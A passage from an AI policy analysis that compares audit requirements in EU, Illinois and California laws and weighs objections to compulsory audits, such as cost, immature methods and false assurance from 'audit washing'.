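| EU Digital Services Act | Independent firm hired by the platform | The platform's duties under the Act | All relevant data and premises | Report within three months, with redactions | 6% of worldwide turnover |
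| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body | The Act's requirements, often through technical standards | For notified bodies, documents and data, and the model if necessary | Declaration of conformity, but no audit report | €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor hired by the developer | The Act's rules and the developer's own framework | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
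| California SB 813 | Organisations designated by the state, if a company chooses to hire one | Methods proposed by each organisation; state criteria for the organisations themselves | Not specified | Yearly report on the organisation's methods | No penalty for going without an audit |

None of the five laws has a public body assign the auditor and pay the fee, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The usual safeguard is a ban on fees that depend on the result, but this doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please the client in the hope of being hired again.

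### The case against compulsory audits

One objection to compulsory audits is their cost. In New York, auditors found that clients often asked first whether an audit was worth the money. A small employer may have to commission an audit of the same tool that hundreds of others use, and then argue with the vendor over data. It would be cheaper to audit the tool once, at the vendor's expense, and have each employer check only how its own recruiters use it. The objection is much weaker for the Illinois law, which exempts any developer with revenue of $500 million or less. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, which should limit duplication.

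Critics can also argue that audit methods aren't ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, and notes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A legislature that writes today's tests into law may force companies to keep using them after researchers have found better ones. New York's median rule is a small example, since it replaced one flawed measure with another.

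*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report favours laws that make companies disclose how they manage risk and let public bodies verify it, so that later rules can rest on better evidence. By that reasoning, the immaturity of audit methods is a reason to require access and publication now and set pass marks later, once auditors know what they can measure.

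The order in which states require audits and set criteria for auditors matters. Illinois will require audits starting on the same day that California's criteria for auditors are due, so the first Illinois audits will probably begin before anyone has used those criteria. Auditors will have to rely on the "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" that the Illinois Act mentions, and hardly any of these exist for frontier AI. On the other hand, New York's law created a market for bias audits within months, and auditors may not develop good standards until somebody has to hire them.

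The most serious objection to these laws is that they can create false assurance by giving official backing to audit washing. Job applicants may assume that any tool with a New York bias audit has passed a test. In Illinois, the public may take a finding that a company "substantially complied" to mean that its model is safe, when the auditor has checked only that the company followed its own plan.

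Legislators can limit this without giving up on audits. They could require every public summary to include the main result, the criteria and what the auditor was not allowed to see. They can also keep an audit from shielding a company in court, as California has done. In lawsuits over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a judge or jury can still find the audited system at fault.
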